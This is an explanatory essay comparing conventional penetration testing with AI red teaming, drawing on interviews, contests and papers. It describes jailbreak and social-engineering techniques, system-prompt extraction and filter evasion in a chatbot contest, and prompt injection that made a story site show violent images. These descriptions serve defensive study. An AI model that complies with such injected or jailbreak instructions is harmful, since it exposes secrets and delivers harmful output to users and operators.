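| Tool writing | Sending thousands of tickets and logging the results | Judging automatically whether a written reply is harmful |
| Reporting | Describing the route, the damage and the repair | Giving a success rate, and explaining a flaw that nobody can fully remove |

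### Reconnaissance and web testing

Joey Melo was a penetration tester until 2025, when he won a contest in attacking chatbots and moved into AI red teaming. He still starts with enumeration, or listing what a target offers. In SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, Melo describes asking a bot about its role and then trying tasks outside that role. If the bot doesn't comply, he works out whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing, because a change of context may overcome a refusal. A web tester similarly distinguishes a page that doesn't exist from one that requires a login.

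A chatbot can also give away facts about the systems around it. *An Ethical Hacker's Mindset Leads to Victory* (Shikarpur, 2025) quotes Melo as saying that a chatbot may reveal its software version, its internal network address and sometimes the open ports it can reach. Someone with network experience can check whether the model made these details up and knows which ones would help an intruder. A tester who has only jailbroken models might overlook a version number, but in Microsoft's video application, an outdated version of FFmpeg was enough for the whole attack.

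Web and identity testing needs the least adjustment, because testers already attack the kinds of databases, accounts and interfaces that surround a model. If Van Tuyl is right that the useful findings mostly concern identity and access, it is also the most valuable of the six skills. The main difference is that a tester can list the fields in a web form and try a range of bad values in each, whereas a ticket is a single field that accepts any sentence. Nobody can test every possible ticket, and a model that behaved well on fifty may fail on the next.

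### Social engineering and exploit chains

In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in late 2022 and early 2023, and sorted their methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They note that many successful attacks resemble social engineering. Con artists use several of the same methods, such as distracting the target, claiming authority, or getting agreement to something small and then gradually asking for more.

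Other techniques have no counterpart in attacks on people. Some interviewees inserted text that programs use to mark the end of an input, or exploited the way models split text into tokens. Others regenerated the answer until they got one they wanted. Someone attacking a model can also often open a new session after a failed attempt, whereas a social engineer may have to abandon a target who becomes suspicious.

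Exploit chaining depends on seeing where a small flaw could lead. In the Cline case, a store of shared files looked harmless until Khan noticed that the nightly publishing job also read from it. This skill carries over to AI systems, but a model makes the chain less reliable. In ordinary software, a step that works once will usually work again under the same conditions. If an attack on a model needs two successive injections, with success rates of 20% and 10%, the whole chain works about 2% of the time, assuming the two are independent. A tester used to dependable exploits might dismiss it, but an attacker who can easily repeat it 200 times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

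### Tools and reports

Security testers have large shared toolkits, such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, that make it easy to combine tools. Sinha and colleagues found nothing comparable for AI in 2025. Most AI red-teaming tools were research code that nobody regularly maintained, and they tested the model but left much of the software around it untested. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to publish their tools and make them work with existing security tools. A penetration tester who can program is well placed to do this, for example by connecting a program that sends tickets with one that reads the payment log.

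The description is a little harsh on PyRIT, which Microsoft's red team had already used on its own products. Red teamers may have less need to write tools themselves, since the models that broke into the AI Security Institute's test network built and repaired their own.

Security testers are also used to keeping records, because clients have to be able to reproduce their findings. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no structured way to track their prompts or the model's answers, and many thought they should have one. Tori Westerhoff, a director on Microsoft's AI Red Team, points to cybersecurity's shared language and understanding of risk as a model for AI security in the company's *AI Testing and Evaluation*.

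Testers have to learn a different standard of proof. One working demonstration is usually enough to prove a conventional flaw, which may be why the security engineer at the 2024 DEF CON exercise began by submitting single jailbreaks.

Repeating the attack doesn't help if the tester misreads the result. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described attackers who regenerate an answer 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model 12% toxic. The 12% applies only to that prompt under those settings.

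### What security training leaves out

Statistics is fairly easy to teach, but learning how models behave takes longer, partly because nobody can look it up in the code. Sinha and colleagues point out that programmers design source code for people to read, while testers mostly have to infer a model's workings from its inputs and outputs. Security testers have some experience with this, because they also meet closed programs whose code they can't read. But flaws in ordinary software tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a wrongly set permission, while a model's failure may come from a few pieces of training data whose effect appears only much later.

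One of Melo's tests shows why a tester needs to know how AI applications handle text. He works from a checklist of about 15 basic AI issues, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from. To see whether a bot learns from its users, he repeats a false claim and later checks whether it appears in the bot's answers. If it does, the developers may have trained the model on his messages. But the software may only have resent the earlier conversation, or stored a note about him that no other user will see. These flaws need different repairs, so the tester has to be able to tell them apart.

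Knowledge of particular harms is the hardest thing to get from security training, because each kind of harm belongs to a different field. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which language models linked speakers of African-American English with lower-prestige jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of Standard American English. A support assistant with the same bias might treat a customer's report of a broken vase as less credible when it is written in African-American English, and a tester who writes every ticket in Standard American English would miss this.

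Microsoft acknowledged gaps of this kind in July 2026, when it announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* explains that many of the highest-risk failures require specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully reproduce. Through EXTRA, Microsoft has funded 18 university labs on six continents. Some study how people attack or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders. Microsoft is also building a network of specialists in particular attacks, languages, cultures and technical fields who can take part in red teaming directly.

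*Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for Tseng's lab in the department of human-centered design through the initiative, called EXTRA. The gifts are unrestricted, so the labs don't have to test Microsoft's products. EXTRA is good publicity, and the announcement included no findings, so it doesn't show that outside specialists catch what Microsoft's staff miss. Still, it is telling that Microsoft's AI Red Team sees a need for outsiders after testing more than 100 products.

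### Attackers with and without a security background

Melo's career is encouraging for penetration testers who want to move into AI red teaming. He taught himself about AI in his own time while working at the security company Packetlabs. In March 2025, another security company, Pangea, ran a contest with $10,000 in prizes, in which players tried to get a chatbot to reveal secret phrases. Shikarpur, writing for Pangea, reports that over 1,000 players sent more than 329,000 prompts. Melo got the top score in each of the three stages. He joined Pangea that June, and later completed all 39 challenges in HackAPrompt 2.0, a jailbreaking competition. He told SecurityWeek that the knowledge and mindset from his years of penetration testing "were very helpful".

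His method looks like a tester's. In the first room, he tried to get the chatbot's system prompt, which contained the phrase, rather than asking for the phrase directly. When filters in the second room stopped his earlier tricks, he disguised his words. The last room took him two full days, and he broke through when he discovered that the phrase was encoded in Ukrainian and Hindi.

Melo's case alone can't show that penetration testing experience caused his success. Shikarpur doesn't break the players down by occupation, so dozens of other penetration testers may have entered and made little progress. Melo had also been studying AI already, spent the whole month on the contest, and describes himself as "quite obsessive". Someone equally obsessive with no security background might have done as well. Not all 1,000 players were serious rivals, either. Only 108 reached the second room, but 86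 of those went on to the third, which suggests that many of the players who never reached the second room lost interest early.

Inie and colleagues interviewed people with much more varied backgrounds, whose jobs included artist, game designer, machine-learning engineer, penetration tester and inventory at a weed farm. The researchers say that, for the first time in history, people could hack computers through natural language, without any particular knowledge of computing. *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025) quotes Inie as later saying that traditional cybersecurity experts "had very little advantage" in the new field.

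The interviews don't establish that stronger claim. Inie and colleagues began with the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others, so they would probably have missed a penetration tester who attacked chatbots privately for clients. They also didn't set out to measure anyone's success. Like Melo's story, their study starts from people who were already good at the task, so it can't show how many others with the same background failed.

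One interview supports Inie fairly directly. A member of a professional red team said the team had begun with a methodical academic framework. When it turned to systems that produce text, it "went back to square one" and built a new set of tools by doing what Twitter users had been doing for months. This was only one team, but it had good reason to reuse its existing methods if they had worked.

The interviews also date from the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, when simple tricks often worked. Melo told SecurityWeek that jailbreaking had since become much harder and that attackers now have to learn their craft. That makes practice more important, but it doesn't show that practice in network security helps.

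### Studies that compare attackers

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) comes closer to a comparison. Its researchers asked 92 people to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, and chose the sample so that half were novices (5 or below) and half experts (6 or above). According to Inie and colleagues' summary, people without computing training or expertise in language models could jailbreak them effectively, but those who rated their knowledge higher tended to succeed more often. However, the groups were based on self-rated knowledge of jailbreaking, so a penetration tester who had never tried it would have counted as a novice.

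*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking of models, compares jailbreaks that domain experts assembled from a pool of techniques with jailbreaks that a program assembled at random from the same pool. The experts' jailbreaks had a higher average success rate against every model.

The experts did not find different weaknesses, though. The researchers compared success rates across ten combinations of model and subject, using the two most vulnerable models, Grok and Gemini. The combinations fell in nearly the same order for the experts as for the random search, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical order. The experts did better mainly by concentrating on a few effective techniques and leaving out those that added nothing or made an attack worse. Because the experts and the random search drew on the same pool of techniques, the comparison can't show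 whether experts would have invented new ones. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of expert.

None of these studies sorts attackers by profession. A fair comparison would need penetration testers, machine-learning engineers and people with neither background, all with similar experience of using chatbots. Each group would get the same application and the same number of hours. Researchers would separately count how often people got the model to misbehave and how often they caused a real harm, such as a false refund.

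### Attacking a model and attacking an application

Counting them separately matters because the two sides may be talking about different tasks. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed mostly attacked a model by talking to it. Van Tuyl and other security consultants describe applications with accounts, databases and cloud services. A game designer could be as good as a penetration tester at getting forbidden text out of a chatbot and still have little idea what to do with a stolen access token.

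*Neurogrid CTF*, a player's account of a 2025 hacking contest, describes an AI category with four challenges. One involved prompt injection against a censorship system. The other three required ordinary software attacks: making a server send a request on the attacker's behalf, making a program load a dangerous file, and reading files outside the permitted folder. A player who knew only jailbreaks would have been stuck on those three. But the organisers probably wanted challenges that suit hackers, so the mix doesn't show how often each kind of flaw occurs in real AI products.

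The two tasks also overlap. Melo, a security tester, won Pangea's contest, which involved only a chatbot, the task where security experience supposedly counts for little. In the other direction, Inie and colleagues interviewed someone who had been shown a website that generated illustrated children's stories by passing a model's text to an image generator. The interviewee saw that the site was open to prompt injection and explained the attack to the other person, who tried it, and the site began displaying pictures of beheadings. Spotting that risk takes some understanding of applications, wherever the interviewee learned it.

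Training companies such as OffSec already sell courses for people who want to move between the two tasks. This is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show whether the people who take the courses find more flaws.

### An evolution of cyber red teaming

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is best understood as a specialised development of cyber red teaming. The defining feature of a red team is that it imitates an attacker. An attacker will go for whichever part of an application is weakest, so a team that tests only the model, or only the software, is not imitating one. Their comparison of research papers suggested that the AI and cyber red-teaming communities each left out roughly what the other covered.

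Sinha and colleagues also argue that extending existing security practices to AI should be faster and cheaper than starting again. Security already has agreed ways to authorise tests, model threats, share tools and disclose flaws, and cyber red teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and internet-connected devices. Sinha and colleagues want security teams to learn randomised testing and ways to look for rare failures, and they accept that a good team could also start from AI specialists and add security expertise.

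The precedents are the weaker part of the argument. An engineer can usually correct the code in a cloud server or an internet-connected camera, but not a language model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions. Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre as a sign that security teams can cope with unpatchable flaws, but such flaws are exceptions in conventional security and the norm in language models.

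### Whether AI needs its own institutions

Others think that AI and conventional software are fundamentally different, so red teams should concentrate on the problems specific to each. According to Sinha and colleagues, supporters of this view want new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties with their own rules. They also fear that treating AI red teaming as part of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on it while the field is changing quickly.

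Harmful answers often can't be traced to a mistake that someone can correct, as conventional flaws usually can. If the same attack works on several companies' models, no single company can repair the problem. Staff trained to handle conventional reports might reject a report of a harmful answer as unreproducible, or accept it and have nothing to ask the developers to fix. OpenAI runs a safety bounty alongside its security bounty, which suggests that it found a single set of rules inadequate.

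Sinha and colleagues answer that the vulnerabilities are of the same kind even if the systems are not. Adversaries don't care whether they are exploiting an AI problem or a software problem, and components that are secure individually can fail in combination. EchoLeak, for example, combined a prompt injection with a faulty link filter. If Aim Labs had had to report these to separate offices, both might have missed how serious the combination was.

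But the claim that the vulnerabilities don't differ is overstated, since Sinha and colleagues devote much of their own paper to AI's new failure modes and unpatchable flaws. The dispute about institutions is also partly separate from the one about skills. The retailer could hire a single mixed team and send its findings to two different places. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, by Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, supports an arrangement in between, with AI disclosure centres modelled on those in cybersecurity. Companies and government agencies would subscribe to tags, such as the name of a model or a type of harm, and receive the matching reports.

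### A wider job than either

Majumdar and colleagues mainly object that AI red teaming starts too late and looks at too little. Red teaming began as a way to question plans, and they think testing a finished product misses that purpose. They propose seven stages of questioning, from a system's inception to its retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The retailer's red team, for example, would ask why an assistant that reads strangers' messages should be able to pay refunds. At retirement, the team would ask what happens to the stored tickets. Lawyers, managers and other non-technical staff would take part, because many of the decisions that lead to failure aren't technical.

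Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who study technology together with the people and institutions around it, raise a related objection. They argue that red teaming inherited from security the idea that a threat is a hostile person trying to break the system. This idea leaves out harms with no attacker, such as a model that reinforces racial stereotypes for everyone who uses it. They interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate collections of test prompts, and found that practitioners' disciplines shaped whether they treated red teaming as exploration or as classification. When thinking about risk, the practitioners also tended to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and who the user was. If testers' backgrounds shape their work in this way, the retailer's choice of testers affects both which failures count as findings and how many the testers find.

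Sinha and colleagues have a partial reply, since they already advise red teams to consult experts on social and psychological harms. But they also stress that red teaming is expensive and the possible risks are very broad, so a team has to put the most serious and likely ones first. A further practical objection is that if red teaming covers everything from the decision to build a system to the deletion of its records, it becomes hard to distinguish from general risk management, and a client can't easily tell when the testers have finished.

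Majumdar and colleagues anticipate some of this. They separate work on the whole system from work on the model, and don't expect an organisation to address every risk a red team identifies. They also admit that cybersecurity practices may not transfer well to AI, because models behave probabilistically and their effects depend on society. That doubt applies at least as much to Sinha and colleagues' proposal.

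Some of the wider questions take little work. The retailer could hold one meeting before the testers arrive to discuss whether the assistant needs to pay refunds. Finding out whether it treats customers differently according to their dialect would take matched tickets, reviewers who know the dialects, and many repeated runs. A penetration tester working backwards from what a fraudster wants would have no reason to check for that difference.
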